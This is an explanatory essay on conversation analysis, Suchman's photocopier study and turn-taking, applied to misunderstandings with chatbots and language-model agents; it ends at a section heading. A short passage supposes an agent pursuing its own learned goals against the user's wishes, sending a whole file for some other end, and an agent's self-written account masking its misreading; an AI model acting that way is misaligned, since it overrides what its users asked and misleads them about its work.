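# How conversation analysis explains breakdowns between people and machine agents

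## How conversation analysis studies shared understanding

Conversation analysts study recordings of naturally occurring interaction to find the methods people use to take turns at talk, show each other what they have understood and fix misunderstandings as they go. The sociologist Harvey Sacks founded the field in California in the 1960s, together with Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson. Linguists, psychologists and computer scientists have since taken it up. Its central concern is mutual intelligibility, which is each party's ability to make sense of what the other is doing well enough to carry on.

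Researchers began applying these methods to machines in the 1980s. The best-known early example is Lucy Suchman's 1987 study of people using the help system of a complex photocopier. *AI in situated action* (Mlynář, de Rijk and colleagues, 2024) reviews 53 publications that study AI in this way and identifies miscommunication as one of three recurring themes.

### Origins in ethnomethodology

Sacks became interested in conversation through recorded calls to a suicide counselling hotline in Los Angeles, and in 1964 he began lecturing on the subject at the University of California. His main influence was the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who had developed ethnomethodology in the 1950s, the study of the everyday methods people use to make their activities recognisable to other members of their society. For example, people in a queue stand in a way that lets a newcomer see that it is a queue,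 and the newcomer uses the same know-how to join the end.

Sacks applied this idea to talk. If people use the same methods to produce and recognise actions, it is easier to explain how they understand each other. In 1965 he told his students that "a culture is an apparatus for generating recognizable actions." In *Conversation Analysis*, a survey of the field, Heritage gives the example of someone saying that a vandal has just damaged their car. This could be a complaint, a request for help or an excuse for being late. The listener has to decide which it is on the spot, because each calls for a different reply, such as sympathy, an offer of a lift or "don't worry about it". The reply then shows how the listener understood the remark.

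So the analyst can study understanding in public, where the participants themselves have to deal with it, without examining their private thoughts. The idea caught on slowly, and the field had produced fewer than twenty papers when Sacks died in 1975. By 2020, according to Heritage, its yearly output had grown about fortyfold.

### Recordings and transcripts

Conversation analysts work from audio and video recordings of talk that would have happened without the research. In *Opening up Closings*, a 1973 paper on how people end conversations, Schegloff and Sacks described their tapes as "not produced by research intervention such as experiment or interview".

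They avoided invented examples and interviews for separate reasons. Sacks objected that scholars can only invent sentences their audience will accept as reasonable, while real talk is full of things nobody would think to make up. A recording also lets the analyst replay a moment many times and lets a sceptical colleague check it.

Interviews fail for another reason: people do most of this work without noticing. Garfinkel's phrase for such practices, which Mlynář and colleagues quote, was "seen but unnoticed". In one of Heritage's excerpts a man named Edgerton offers to do some shopping for a family after an injury. Michael, who takes the call, is silent for 0.7 seconds, then begins with "Well", thanks him warmly and declines. That pause is about the length at which refusals become likely, and at which listeners in experiments start to expect one. Michael could hardly have reported it in an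 interview. (The 0.7-second threshold itself comes from measurement and experiment. Sacks distrusted both as starting points, but his successors now use them alongside close analysis of recordings.)

Jefferson devised the notation that most transcripts still follow. It looks forbidding, but a reader can get by with a handful of symbols. Most of these appear in the appendix to *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation*, the 1974 paper by Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson that set out the rules of turn-taking.

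| Symbol | What it marks |
|---|---|
| (0.7) | Silence, in seconds and tenths of a second |
| [ | The point where one person's talk overlaps another's |
| = | No gap at all between one piece of talk and the next |
| : | A stretched sound; more colons mean a longer stretch |
| - | A word or sound that the speaker cuts off |
| CAPITALS | Louder talk |
| . , ? | Intonation, whatever the grammar of the sentence |
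| (word) | The transcriber's best guess at an unclear word |
| ((nods)) | Something other than speech |

Transcribers also bend the spelling ("didju", "wz") to keep some of the actual sound.

### One exchange, step by step

The following exchange is invented, and Sacks distrusted invented examples. It serves only to show the basic terms together.

Ana and Ben share an office. In line 1 of the transcript, Ana asks, "Can you send Priya the budget?" Line 2 is a silence of 0.9 seconds, written (0.9). In line 3, Ben asks, "The whole thing?" In line 4, Ana answers, "Just the summary." In line 5, Ben says "Okay" and sends the file, which the transcriber records as ((sends file)).

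Ana's request and Ben's compliance form an **adjacency pair**, two linked actions where the first makes the second expected and its absence noticeable. Other examples are a question and its answer, a greeting and a return greeting, and an offer and its acceptance or refusal. Schegloff and Sacks define the pair as two adjacent utterances by different speakers, in a fixed order and of matching type. Ben's question and Ana's answer, in lines 3 and 4, form a smaller pair between the request and the compliance. Everyone involved can tell that the request stays open until line 5.

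Conversation needs pairs because, as Schegloff and Sacks point out, people talk one turn at a time and nothing guarantees that a hoped-for reply will ever come. If it does not come in the next turn, that turn may go to something else, and so may the one after it. A pair sets when the reply is due. It also lets Ana see, from what Ben does next, whether he understood her and whether he is willing.

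The silence of nine tenths of a second in line 2 is Ben's, because Ana has just made a request of him and his response is due. Schegloff introduced the term "conditional relevance" in *Sequencing in Conversational Openings* (1968) for the way a first action makes a second one due. If Ben goes on saying nothing, Ana can ask again, complain, or conclude that he would rather not. At line 2 she cannot yet know whether he will refuse or ask a question.

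Line 3 settles how Ben understood line 1. He took "Can you" as a request, not a question about his abilities, and he knows who Priya is, but he can't work out how much of the budget Ana wants sent. This is **next-turn evidence**, meaning what a reply reveals about how its speaker understood the turn before it. Sacks and colleagues called this a "proof procedure" for the analyst, because participants have to show each other how they understood the last turn, and an analyst with the tape can see it too. The analyst's reading of line 1 therefore has to be consistent with Ben's, and can't rest only on the analyst's own sense of what the English means.

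A reply can show how the speaker understood the previous remark, as in a recorded conversation in Heritage. A health visitor, at home with a new mother and father, remarks that the baby is enjoying whatever he is chewing on. The father agrees. The mother says that the baby isn't hungry, because he has just had his bottle. She has heard a possible criticism, while the father has heard small talk. Their replies show the health visitor both understandings, which she can then accept or correct.

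On Heritage's three-step model, it takes three turns for an understanding to become shared. The second turn shows the first speaker how the listener took the first, and the third shows the listener whether that was right. In an example Heritage takes from Schegloff, Marty comes up to Loes's desk and asks whether she has a calendar. Loes says yes and reaches for her desk calendar. Marty asks whether she has one that hangs on the wall, and Loes says, "Oh, you want one." Her reach had already shown that she thought he wanted to look something up, when he actually wanted a calendar to take away.

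"Proof" is too strong a word for what a next turn provides. A next turn shows how its speaker treated the previous turn, and some next turns show very little. Suppose Ben had said "Okay" in line 3 and emailed all sixty pages. His "Okay" would have sounded the same as if he had understood, and the recording would contain no sign of trouble until Priya opened the attachment.

Ana said "Priya", with no surname or job title, because she was talking to Ben, who works with Priya. Sacks and colleagues call this **recipient design**, the ways speakers fit their talk to the particular people they are addressing. It shapes which words and topics speakers choose, and whether something needs saying at all. Ana was right that "Priya" would be enough for Ben, but she slightly misjudged "the budget", which became the **trouble source**, the word, turn or action that a repair treats as the problem.

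### Repair

Repair covers the practices by which participants deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. The founding account is a 1977 paper by Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*. They chose "repair" over "correction" because much of the repair they recorded didn't correct an error. A speaker searching for a forgotten name has made no error, and one who says "the bell r-" and restarts with "the doorbell rang" is replacing a word that wasn't wrong. Many obvious mistakes also go unrepaired. No one can therefore list in advance which parts of talk will need repair. Sacks and Schegloff had written more bluntly that "all talk is repairable" in a manuscript from about 1971.

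The person who starts a repair need not be the one who completes it. Separating the two steps gives four types.

| Who starts the repair | Who completes it | Example from Schegloff and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker of the trouble source | The same speaker | A woman talks of people who left "this year", then adds "I mean this quarter" |
| Someone else | Speaker of the trouble source | Dan says that Al is here today. Roger asks, "He is?" Dan replies, "Well he was." |
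| Speaker of the trouble source | Someone else | A speaker can't think of Mr Watts's first name, and the listener supplies "Dan Watts" |
| Someone else | Someone else | A speaker says the group was just "playing around". The listener offers "fooling around", and the speaker accepts it |

Ben and Ana's repair belongs in the second row because Ben pointed to the trouble and Ana fixed it. It is also a second-position repair because it began in the turn right after the trouble source. If Ben had instead said that sixty pages were on their way, Ana could have replied, "No, I meant the summary." That would be a third-position repair, which the original speaker makes after a reply reveals a misunderstanding.

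Some of the four types are much more common than others. In the recordings, speakers mostly correct themselves, and Schegloff and colleagues argue that conversation is organised to bring this about. They call this a **preference for self-correction**. "Preference" here is a technical term for the way conversation is organised, not for what anyone likes or wants. This organisation works case by case, roughly as follows.

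The speaker gets the first chances to start a repair, during the turn that contains the trouble and in the brief pause after it. Most repairs start there, and most of those succeed before anyone else speaks. The listener gets the next chance, and the speaker gets another in the third turn. Nearly all repairs begin within these three turns.

Listeners also give speakers time to correct themselves. In one excerpt, three children are playing water tag, and Steven, who is "it", counts aloud and goes from "six" to "eleven eight nine ten". The other two could have questioned "eleven" immediately, but they wait until he reaches ten. Adults often wait a little past the end of the turn, which leaves a short gap and gives the speaker another chance to fix the mistake. (Ben's 0.9 seconds could be a gap of this sort.) When listeners do step in, they tend to point out the problem and let the speaker fix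 it, even when they plainly know the answer. For example, when Ken says that someone likes "that waider over there", Al asks, "Wait-er?" and Ken replies, "Waitress, sorry."

Listeners tend to avoid correcting a speaker outright. According to the paper, a listener who understands well enough to supply the correction also understands well enough to give the reply that was due, and should simply reply. Correcting the speaker instead is an extra step, and speakers tend to hear it as disagreement. So when people do correct others, they soften it with "you mean narrow?" or an "I think", or turn it into a joke. Parents with small children seem to be an exception. Schegloff and colleagues suggest that correction by others is a way of treating someone as not yet able to monitor their own talk, though they say this rests on passing observation and a limited amount of tape.

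They give no counts for the main claim either. Their large collection of recordings and dozens of excerpts are persuasive about how the arrangement works, but less so about how lopsided the numbers are. Mark Dingemanse and colleagues later counted the repairs that someone other than the speaker starts. These occur about once every 1.4 minutes, a figure cited in Abbaschian's (2026) *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, and take similar forms in widely separated languages. The figure leaves out repairs that speakers start on their own talk, so it doesn't show the proportions. Repair sometimes fails, as when Roger asks Ken what he thinks, Ken says "Hm?", and Roger tells him to forget it. But in the vast majority of cases it is quick and it works, which is probably why people rarely remember doing it.

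### Clark's grounding and joint action

The psychologist Herbert Clark studied much the same events with a different approach. He saw a conversation as a **joint action**, an activity that people carry out by coordinating their separate actions, as two people do when they get a sofa through a doorway. Neither can do their half alone, and each has to keep track of what the other is doing. When Ana asks for the file and Ben sends it, they are carrying out one such activity, and they coordinate it by talking.

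Coordination of this kind needs **grounding**, Clark's term for establishing that something has been understood well enough for present purposes. In the first phase, the speaker presents an utterance. In the second, the addressee accepts it by giving evidence of understanding, such as a nod, an "uh huh", a relevant next turn or continued attention. If the evidence is weak, the pair keep working until they have enough. How much they need depends on what they are doing. For example, people read a phone number back digit by digit but accept a vague anecdote without checking the details.

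Clark also held that people try to keep their combined effort low. In an experiment he ran with Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs, pairs of people had to pick out hard-to-describe shapes over several rounds. One pair first described a shape as a person who seemed to be ice skating with two arms stuck out in front. By the sixth round they could just say "the ice skater", because they had settled on a description together.

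A conversation analyst could agree with nearly all of this. But Clark also holds that grounding produces a mutual belief, meaning that Ana believes Ben has understood, Ben believes it too, and each takes the other to believe it. The conversation analyst describes only what Ana and Ben did and said in front of each other, and makes no claim about what either of them believed.

Clark's version explains what the recording alone does not, such as Ana's assumption, before she spoke, that Ben knows Priya. It also predicts when people will put more effort into understanding each other, for instance when an error is likely or when they know they have little in common. But nobody can observe a mutual belief, and critics have objected that a researcher would need to see into both people's minds at once. Conversation analysts tie every claim to a moment on the recording, so they can say little about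 a misunderstanding that never shows in the conversation.

The choice between the two accounts has practical consequences when one party is a machine. An analyst who studies only conduct can examine a person talking to a computer without first deciding whether the computer believes anything. But a program can produce "Got it" as easily as Ben can say "Okay". What happens next depends on whether the program has understood, and the words alone do not show that.

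### Chatbots, agents and two senses of misalignment

A **chatbot** is a program that replies to what a person types or says. Most current chatbots run on a language model, a system that has learned from a very large amount of text to produce a plausible continuation of the text it receives. Developers then train the model further to give useful answers. Because a chatbot replies in words, a user can usually see on the screen if it has misread the question, and can object.

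A **language-model agent** uses the same kind of model to carry out a task. The software around the model gives it tools, such as a web browser, a file system or an email account. The model chooses an action, and the software executes it and returns the result. This cycle may repeat, perhaps hundreds of times, before the user sees anything. If Ana had given her request to an agent, it might have found a file named "budget", attached it and sent the email. If the agent had misread her request in the first step, the email would have gone out with that mistake.

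Abbaschian calls a misunderstanding undetected when neither party recognises that it has occurred, and gives a hypothetical example of how one could spread. A head of state asks an AI assistant to write to a defence ministry but doesn't specify whether the ministry should prepare for an action or carry it out, because the answer seems obvious. The assistant chooses the more serious reading without mentioning that there was a choice. The ministry's own assistant takes the letter for an order, and the minister, reading a summary with no hedges in it, thinks it is urgent. Each step is an ordinary misreading, but none prompts anyone to ask "Do you mean prepare?", so by the end the error looks official. The example doesn't show how often such chains form, but it shows why the absence of a clarifying turn matters more than the size of the original mistake.

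**Misalignment in practice** is action that departs from what the user wanted, whatever the cause. Conversation analysis is most useful for explaining cases caused by a misunderstanding that nobody repaired. In AI safety research, "misalignment" often means that a model pursues goals of its own, learned in training, that conflict with what its developers or users want. Such goals are one possible cause of misalignment in practice, so the two senses can overlap. For example, a model might send Priya the whole budget because it has goals of its own, or because it took "the budget" to mean the whole file.

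Asking what a clarification would have changed helps distinguish a misunderstanding from a difference in aims. If the agent would have sent only the summary after Ana said "just the summary," the trouble lay in understanding, and repair is the right tool. If the agent interpreted her request correctly but sent the whole file to serve some other end, there is no misunderstanding to repair, even if it asked all the right questions first.

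## What the photocopier could not perceive

Lucy Suchman arrived at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in 1979 as a doctoral student in anthropology. Xerox had recently launched a large photocopier with many features. Its advertisement showed a figure in a scientist's white coat and promised that users only had to press a green start button, but customers complained that the machine was "too complicated". In *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, the 2007 second edition of her book on the photocopier study, Suchman recalls that customer service managers travelled from Rochester, New York, to ask PARC's researchers for help.

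The complaint puzzled the machine's designers, because even a complex photocopier is fairly simple. Suchman spent about 20 hours watching new users in offices. They were visibly confused and so was she, which convinced her that she needed video. She and her colleagues then installed one of the copiers at PARC and filmed co-workers trying to use it. The co-workers were real scientists and engineers, like the figure in the advertisement, and they had trouble too. She concluded that they lacked familiarity with this particular machine, and that knowing about technology in general did not make up for it.

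Her colleagues meanwhile built an "expert help system", a computer and screen attached to the copier to coach people through each job. Suchman filmed a second series of people, some of them eminent computer scientists, using the copier with this help. *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985), the thesis that became her 1987 book, uses conversation analysis to examine those recordings.

Everyone in Suchman's recordings was using the system for the first time, because its instructions were supposed to be enough for people with no introduction to it. They often worked in pairs, which Suchman encouraged. Two people sharing a job have to tell each other what they think is going on, so the microphone picked up reasoning that a lone user would have kept private.

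The examples in Suchman's book come from a laboratory, as Rooksby points out in *Wild in the laboratory*, though later writers sometimes cite the book as if it were a field study. Suchman gave her volunteers jobs that she had seen new users struggle with in offices, then left them alone, so their talk was not naturally occurring. The recordings show in detail how a breakdown develops, but not how often breakdowns happen in a working office.

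### How the system kept track of a user

A job began with on-screen questions about the original and the copies, such as whether the original was bound. The program matched the answers to a type of job, and each type had a plan, which was a fixed series of steps. From then on, the program treated that plan as the user's own. The designers reasoned that the user received the plan as instructions and was following them, and so must be following the plan.

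The program tracked the user's progress through sensors and on-screen selections. It could detect someone opening or closing a cover, or putting paper into a tray. Each display therefore ended with an instruction whose effect the machine could detect, and that effect brought up the next display. The machine might not detect whether the user had followed the other instructions on the same display. For example, one display had instructions to lay a book face down on the glass, centre it and then slide a cover across. The machine could detect only the movement of the cover. The next display would still have appeared if the book had been crooked or missing, and the user would have taken it as confirmation that every step so far was correct.

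The program started from the last step and worked backwards until it found a requirement that the user had not yet met, then showed the instructions for that step. This kept it from telling people to do things they had already done. One pair, copying from a book, found that their page was too large and started again with the reduction feature on. The book was still on the glass and the cover was still closed, so the program went directly to the Start button. One of the two had predicted this, because a little start box had come up "in the past". The program had no record of what had happened before and relied only on the cover being closed, which was enough on this occasion.

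The same method later failed for the same pair. They wanted two-sided copies of the book, but the copier could make these only from loose pages, so they had first made a loose master copy, as the instructions required. When the two-sided copies came out in the wrong order, they decided to try again. They left the job description as two-sided copies from a bound document, since that was still what they were making. The program sent them back to the first step, opening the part of the machine that handles books.

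The two users waited, and one expected the machine to move on once it detected that they had already done that step. Then they tried to trick it by opening and closing the part in question. Suchman notes that this would have worked if they had also opened and closed a smaller cover inside. Finally, one suggested going back to the question about whether the original was bound, and the other agreed ("Not anymore") that they should answer no.

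The users' answer, "bound", was correct for the book they had started with but not for the loose pages they now held. Anyone standing beside them would have seen that the pages were loose. The program had only their first answer and could not detect the change until they thought to update that answer.

### Four columns

Suchman divided her transcripts into four columns to show the information available to the users and to the machine. The first column records what the users said and did that the machine could not detect, and the second records the few actions it could. The third shows what the machine did that the users could see, mainly its displays, and the fourth gives the designer's reason for each of those responses.

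The two middle columns are all that users and machine had in common. In a 1986 talk, published with an afterword in *Talk with Machines, Redux* (Suchman, 2021), Suchman compared the machine's view of its users to looking through a pinhole. Her own view was much better, and she could usually tell what people were trying to do. The layout made her ask how she knew, and the answer was mostly in the first column. People read instructions aloud, which showed what they were working on, and their questions to each other showed where they were stuck.

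The pairs produced plenty of the next-turn evidence found in ordinary conversation, but they did so by talking to each other, and the copier could not hear them because it had no microphone.

### What people expected of the machine

The users treated each display as a reply to what they had just done. Suchman identifies three expectations they brought from dealing with people.

They assumed that a new instruction confirmed their last action. If they had got something wrong, surely the machine would not have moved on.

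If nothing happened, users assumed they had left something unfinished. This assumption often helped them. One pair had to remove their copies from the output tray, but took the papers out of the document handler instead. After fifteen seconds with no response from the copier, one of them looked at the instruction again, said "Oh, the output tray", and found the right one. The copier's silence prompted a repair, much as a pause after a remark can lead a speaker to correct it.

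When the copier repeated an instruction, users took it to mean either "do that again", as when copying the next page of a book, or "you did that wrong, fix it". People use repetition in both ways. But the copier also repeated an instruction when the user had unknowingly undone an earlier step, which users had not experienced in conversation. A person who sees that a request has been misunderstood rarely repeats it word for word, and instead rephrases it or says which part went wrong.

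Suchman finds the nearest human parallel in Schegloff's work on telephone calls. On a bad line, both people may keep saying "hello" because neither can tell whether the other's "hello" is an answer or a new attempt to get through. They stop repeating it when one of them asks "Can you hear me?", which can only be a question, but the copier had no equivalent.

### The loop

To copy from a book, users had to open the Bound Document Aid by pulling a latch and lifting a large section of the machine up and to the left, which exposed a glass plate. A smaller part inside, the document cover, slid across the book. The trouble began with the instruction to slide the document cover left until it latched.

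Several pairs took "document cover" to mean the whole aid and shut it. Conversation analysts would call that phrase the trouble source. The table shows one pass through the loop in Suchman's four columns.

| What users said and did, undetected | What the machine detected | What the display showed | The designer's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| They read the instruction about the document cover and decide that it means the whole aid | The aid closes | Instructions for opening the aid | Copying a book requires an open aid |
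| They decide that they must have closed the cover correctly, and follow the new instructions | The aid opens | Instructions for placing the book and closing the cover | The aid is open, so the book comes next |

One user doubted that they had followed the instruction. It had said to slide something left, and she remarked that she had "just banged it down". But the display had changed, and her partner had already taken this as a sign that they had done it. Closing the aid was the only wrong move at that point that would have made the machine respond. After any other mistake, it would have done nothing, and they would probably have gone back to the instruction.

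The pairs got out of the loop, or tried to, in different ways. One pair reread the instructions for opening the aid, saying "We did that" after each. They then chose "Change task description", apparently hoping for a next step, and got the opening questions about their job again. When they asked for help, the system offered to explain those questions, but they needed to know why the questions had come back.

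Another pair thought they had done everything on the display and concluded that the machine must be about to start on its own. When it didn't, they decided that the book must be lying badly on the glass and that the machine wanted them to move it. This was sensible, but the copier could not detect how the book was lying. The designers had foreseen that people might ask about closing the cover, but they had explained only why to close it (it shields the eyes), and the pair wanted to know which part the cover was. Much later one of them noticed the word "slide", looked for a part that slides, and found the cover.

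A person watching could have cleared up this misunderstanding in seconds by saying, "No, the little cover inside." Such a third-position repair depends on comparing what someone did with what the instruction asked for. The program instead compared the state of the machine with the plan, found the aid closed, and showed how to open it.

### The false alarm

A different pair wanted five two-sided copies of a bound document. As before, they had to make one unbound master copy, page by page, and then run it through the automatic feeder. An overview at the start explained the two stages, but the pair evidently hadn't understood it.

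They copied the first page. The display showed instructions to slide the cover back and remove the original, and a single sheet came out. "We're supposed to have 5 copies and we only got one," one of them said. The other looked at the output and asked, "What do we do then?" Both studied the display for a long time.

The users had done what the design required, and one sheet was the correct result at that stage. But the evidence seemed to conflict, because the instruction implied that they had succeeded and the output tray implied that they had failed. Suchman calls this a **false alarm**, a case where the user finds evidence of an error although none was made. The users asked "What do we do then?" to find a remedy, but the machine offered only the next step of the plan, which made sense only to someone who already understood that the first stage produced a single copy.

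The misunderstanding lasted well beyond this page. Later in the same recording, the two of them were waiting for the machine to deliver the other four copies by itself. After eleven seconds without a response, one suggested that they might have to do the whole thing five times. They needed to lower the document handler until it latched, as instructed on the display, to reach the second stage. Suchman suggests they could only have understood this instruction as tidying up, like putting the bowls away after baking a cake.

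In a false alarm, users at least know that something is off, even if they are wrong about what. A person within earshot could have corrected them, but the machine could not detect their surprise and so could not explain the two stages again.

### The garden path

In the third case the mistake was real and nobody noticed it. Two people wanted four copies of an unbound document with three pages. The copier's automatic feeder took all the pages at once, and the display said so. Earlier copiers took one page at a time, and the users seem to have acted on that experience without reading the instruction. (Designers often complain that people ignore instructions. Suchman's explanation is that people skip them when they believe they already know what to do.)

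It went as follows.

1. One user put only the first page in the feeder. The sensors registered a document, which satisfied the instruction to load the originals, and the display moved on to the Start button.
2. She pressed Start and the machine made four copies of the page. "So it made four of the first?" she asked, looking at the display. It said that the copies had been made, which fitted her idea of the job as well as the designer's.
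3. She took out the first page and put in the second, ready for the next round. For the program the job was over, and what remained was to clear the trays. It found a document in the feeder and displayed the instruction to remove the original.
4. She read this aloud and reported that she had moved the original and put in the next one. As far as she was concerned it was now the machine's turn. The program would do nothing until the feeder was empty.

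This is a **garden path**, Suchman's term for a user error that the machine accepts as correct, so that it goes unnoticed. The user made the mistake in the first step, but it caused no trouble until the third. By then the machine had responded normally twice, so the user had good reason to think that the loading had gone well.

Her question in step 2 was the time to catch the misunderstanding. Anyone who knows the machine could tell from "four of the first" that there are more pages and that she expects to feed them in one at a time. People often catch misunderstandings from such clues. Suchman quotes a medical interview in which a doctor asks whether the patient has ever had palpitations. The patient says no, her feet don't hurt, though they sometimes swell. Her reply answers the yes-or-no question and could be recorded as "no" on a form. But the doctor realizes that she doesn't know the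 word, explains that it means the heart beating very fast, and asks again.

Suchman concedes that a sensor that counted pages would also have caught the copier mistake. She regards this as a substitute for hearing the question, and expects that other versions of the problem would be harder to test for. The designers had, after all, foreseen this error and written an instruction against it. She describes such misunderstandings as trivial between people face to face but "fatal" between a person and this machine.

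### Plans as resources

Most artificial intelligence researchers of Suchman's day held that people act by forming a plan and carrying it out, and that they understand each other by working out each other's plans. The photocopier's help system put this theory into practice, and Suchman used its failures to question the theory.

Suchman's thesis opens with a contrast between two navigators, taken from the anthropologist Thomas Gladwin. The European navigator plots a course and keeps to it. The navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, sets off towards a destination and responds to the wind, waves and stars along the way. At any moment he can point to his destination, but he cannot describe his course in advance. She argues that all action is fundamentally like the Trukese navigator's, including the European's as he follows his chart.

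She compares a plan to a map. A map can leave out most of the landscape because the traveller will have it in front of them, and a plan or instruction can be short because its user will be able to see what it refers to. A plan or instruction helps people decide what to do next, explain themselves to others and judge afterwards how things went, but it does not settle what they do at each moment, because no description covers everything they will meet.

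In one recording, a user told to lift "up and to the left" struggled with the latch. After her partner read the instruction out again, she looked at the picture, said "Oh, the whole thing", and raised the entire upper section. She learned from the latch's resistance that she had misunderstood the instruction, and from the picture how she had misunderstood it. In another recording, a user pushed down on the latch and the aid began to open, which surprised both people. They understood what the instruction had meant only after this happened.

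Suchman argues that people have to improvise to follow a plan even when everything goes smoothly. The pair who opened the aid at the first attempt still had to find the latch, decide which way to push it and recognise that it had worked. According to Suchman, readers commonly take her to mean that people improvise only when things don't go to plan.

Suchman's recordings are strong evidence about how people use instructions. People repeatedly read the same sentence, act on it in different ways and learn what it meant from the machine's response. The recordings are weaker evidence about the plans people make for themselves. The copier's plan was its designer's, and users were seeing it for the first time, one display at a time. They could have failed to share that plan while following plans of their own, and the woman who loaded one page seems to have had a very definite one. Suchman bases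 her general claim about plans more on the work of philosophers and sociologists, above all Garfinkel, than on the recordings.

### Vera and Simon's objection

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, defended the planning view. By the early 1990s, "situated action" had become the name for a loose family of views about mind and behaviour. According to Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, proponents of these views held that symbol systems, meaning models that store and manipulate representations of the world, cannot explain how people interact with their surroundings, and that planning and representation are irrelevant to everyday activity. Vera and Simon disputed both claims.

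The copier's failures aren't hard to explain in symbolic terms. The help system had a few sensors, no memory of earlier attempts and one fixed plan for each job. Any planner so badly informed will fail, and its failures are little evidence about better planners. Suchman's own history of the field includes planners that coped with surprises. Shakey, a robot built at the Stanford Research Institute from the mid-1960s, estimated its position and the error accumulating in that estimate. When the error grew too large, a program used a camera to locate the robot. NOAH, a later system from the same institute, gave a person instructions and then asked whether they had carried them out.

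NOAH also shows the limit of this defence. It treated a "yes" as proof that the person had understood and correctly followed the instruction, but the user with one page in the feeder would have said yes despite the mistake.

Suchman (1993) replied in the same journal issue with *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action*. The charge that she considered planning irrelevant does not fit what she wrote in 1985. There she described plans as among the things people use to act and to account for their actions, but denied that plans determine the action. On this point the two sides differed more in tone than in substance, since a symbolic theorist can readily agree that people have to fill in a plan as they go along.

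They did disagree over whether a program could do the filling in. In a reply, *Situated action*, Clancey (1993) distinguished the representations in a computer model from those in a brain, though both tend to be called "symbols". Those in a computer model are descriptions that a person has written and stored, while those in a brain are neither fixed nor written in a code. Describing a person's action in symbols therefore doesn't show that the person acted by consulting symbols. *Situated cognition*, a later paper on the dispute, credits Vera and Simon with rebutting many of the claims but finds that they overlooked an important reading of the situated arguments. It traces the debate to puzzles familiar from the history of philosophy and psychology.

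The copier's breakdowns don't settle the dispute, because both sides would have predicted them, one because the program had too little information and the other because no stored description could have been enough. A designer could fix the loop with one extra rule (if the aid closes at this point, explain that the cover is inside it) and the garden path with a page counter. Each fix deals with a mistake that someone has already seen. Suchman thought the list of such mistakes was endless, which is plausible, but a single prototype with a handful of sensors could not prove it.

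### The same columns with a current agent

A language-model agent would do much better with these users, mainly because far more of their actions would fall into the second column. It can take in typed words, files and images of a screen. If the pair with the single copy had typed their complaint, a current model would very probably have explained the two stages. It could have worked out from "four of the first" that there were more pages. With a record of the earlier steps, it would not need to be told that the book had become a pile of loose sheets. It also isn't restricted to remedies that a designer wrote in advance, so the difficulty of listing every mistake limits it less than it limited the copier.

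In 2021 Suchman still held that there had been little progress towards machines capable of social interaction, and that her original argument stood. The first claim now looks wrong, because people correct language models in ordinary words and the models often respond appropriately. Whether her original argument still stands depends on which of the copier's limits one considers.

The first column, which records what the machine cannot perceive, would still have entries today. An agent receives what people type, upload or give it access to. It does not receive a remark to a colleague across the desk, a puzzled look at a printout, or the phone call that changed what the user needed. The woman at the feeder had no complaint. She asked her question in passing, to the partner beside her, and probably would not have stopped to type it. Garden paths are hard to catch because the people on them think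 things are going well and so have little reason to write to the machine.

The agent's own checks are a second weak point. The copier treated a document in the feeder as evidence that the user had loaded the right pages. An agent can check much more closely, but it has to judge what it finds by its own understanding of the request. If it misreads Ana's request for the budget, it can open the attachment, confirm that this is the current budget, check Priya's address and verify that the email went out, and Priya will still get all sixty pages even though every check succeeded.

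Users may now see even less of what the machine is doing. Copier users saw a new display after almost every action, and Suchman could fill in her fourth column, the reasons for the machine's behavior, from the designer's written steps. A language model has no such list of reasons. If it completes a long series of actions before reporting back, the user sees a result and a short account of how the agent got there, written by the same agent that may have misread the request.

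## How people and machines take turns

Suchman's copier and its users took turns through the copier's display, which changed whenever the machine detected an action. People in conversation change speakers every few seconds without such a display, usually with only a brief gap or overlap. Engineers have spent years trying to build voice systems that can do the same.

### The rules for who speaks next

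In their 1974 paper, Sacks and colleagues set out to explain some obvious facts about their recorded conversations. People nearly always talk one at a time, overlaps are common but brief, and many changes of speaker happen with no gap. Yet, unlike in an organised debate, nobody decides beforehand who will speak when or for how long.

Their explanation starts with the units that make up a turn. In English a unit can be a sentence, a clause, a phrase or a single word, such as "What?" Partway through a unit, listeners can usually tell roughly what it will take to finish it. When Ana has got as far as "Can you send Priya the", Ben knows that at least one more word is coming and that her request could end after that word. Sacks and colleagues call this **projection**. The point where a unit could be complete is a **transition-relevance place**, because a change of speaker becomes relevant there.

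A speaker who gets a turn has the right to one unit. At the end of that unit, the following rules apply in order.

1. If the speaker has selected someone to go next, for example by asking them a question by name, that person has the right and the duty to speak. Nobody else does.
2. If the speaker has selected nobody, anyone may start, and whoever starts first gets the turn.
3. If nobody starts, the speaker may go on but does not have to.
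4. If the speaker goes on, the same rules apply again at the next transition-relevance place, and so on until someone else takes over.

The order puts everyone under slight time pressure. A speaker who wants to choose who speaks next has to do it before the unit ends, because after that anyone may start. A listener who wants to speak has to start quickly, because the current speaker may otherwise carry on.

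A small change in wording can help select the next speaker. In one recording, Sy asks whether Jim saw *Death of a Salesman* the night before, and Jim says no. Sy asks, "Never seen it?", which only makes sense as a question to Jim. Then Sy asks, "Ever seen it?", and Jay answers yes. The change from "never" to "ever" helps pass the question from Jim to Jay.

The rules also explain why speakers overlap. Two people may start at once because the first to start gets the turn, or a speaker may add something after the unit could have ended. When one speaker in the recordings asks "you been down here before, haven't you", another answers "yeah" during "haven't you". Such overlaps tend to be short because they begin where the first speaker was about to stop.

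Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, checked these claims on about 38 hours of American telephone calls. Both people talked at once only 3.8 per cent of the time. In a sample of 200 overlaps, 73 per cent involved a **backchannel** or a brief word of agreement. A backchannel is a short sound, such as "mm hm", that a listener makes to show attention without claiming the turn.

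Under these rules, where a silence falls matters more than how long it lasts. If Ana stops after "Can you send Priya the", she hasn't reached a transition-relevance place, so the turn is still hers. If she stops after "Can you send Priya the budget", it is Ben's turn to speak.

### Why listeners must predict

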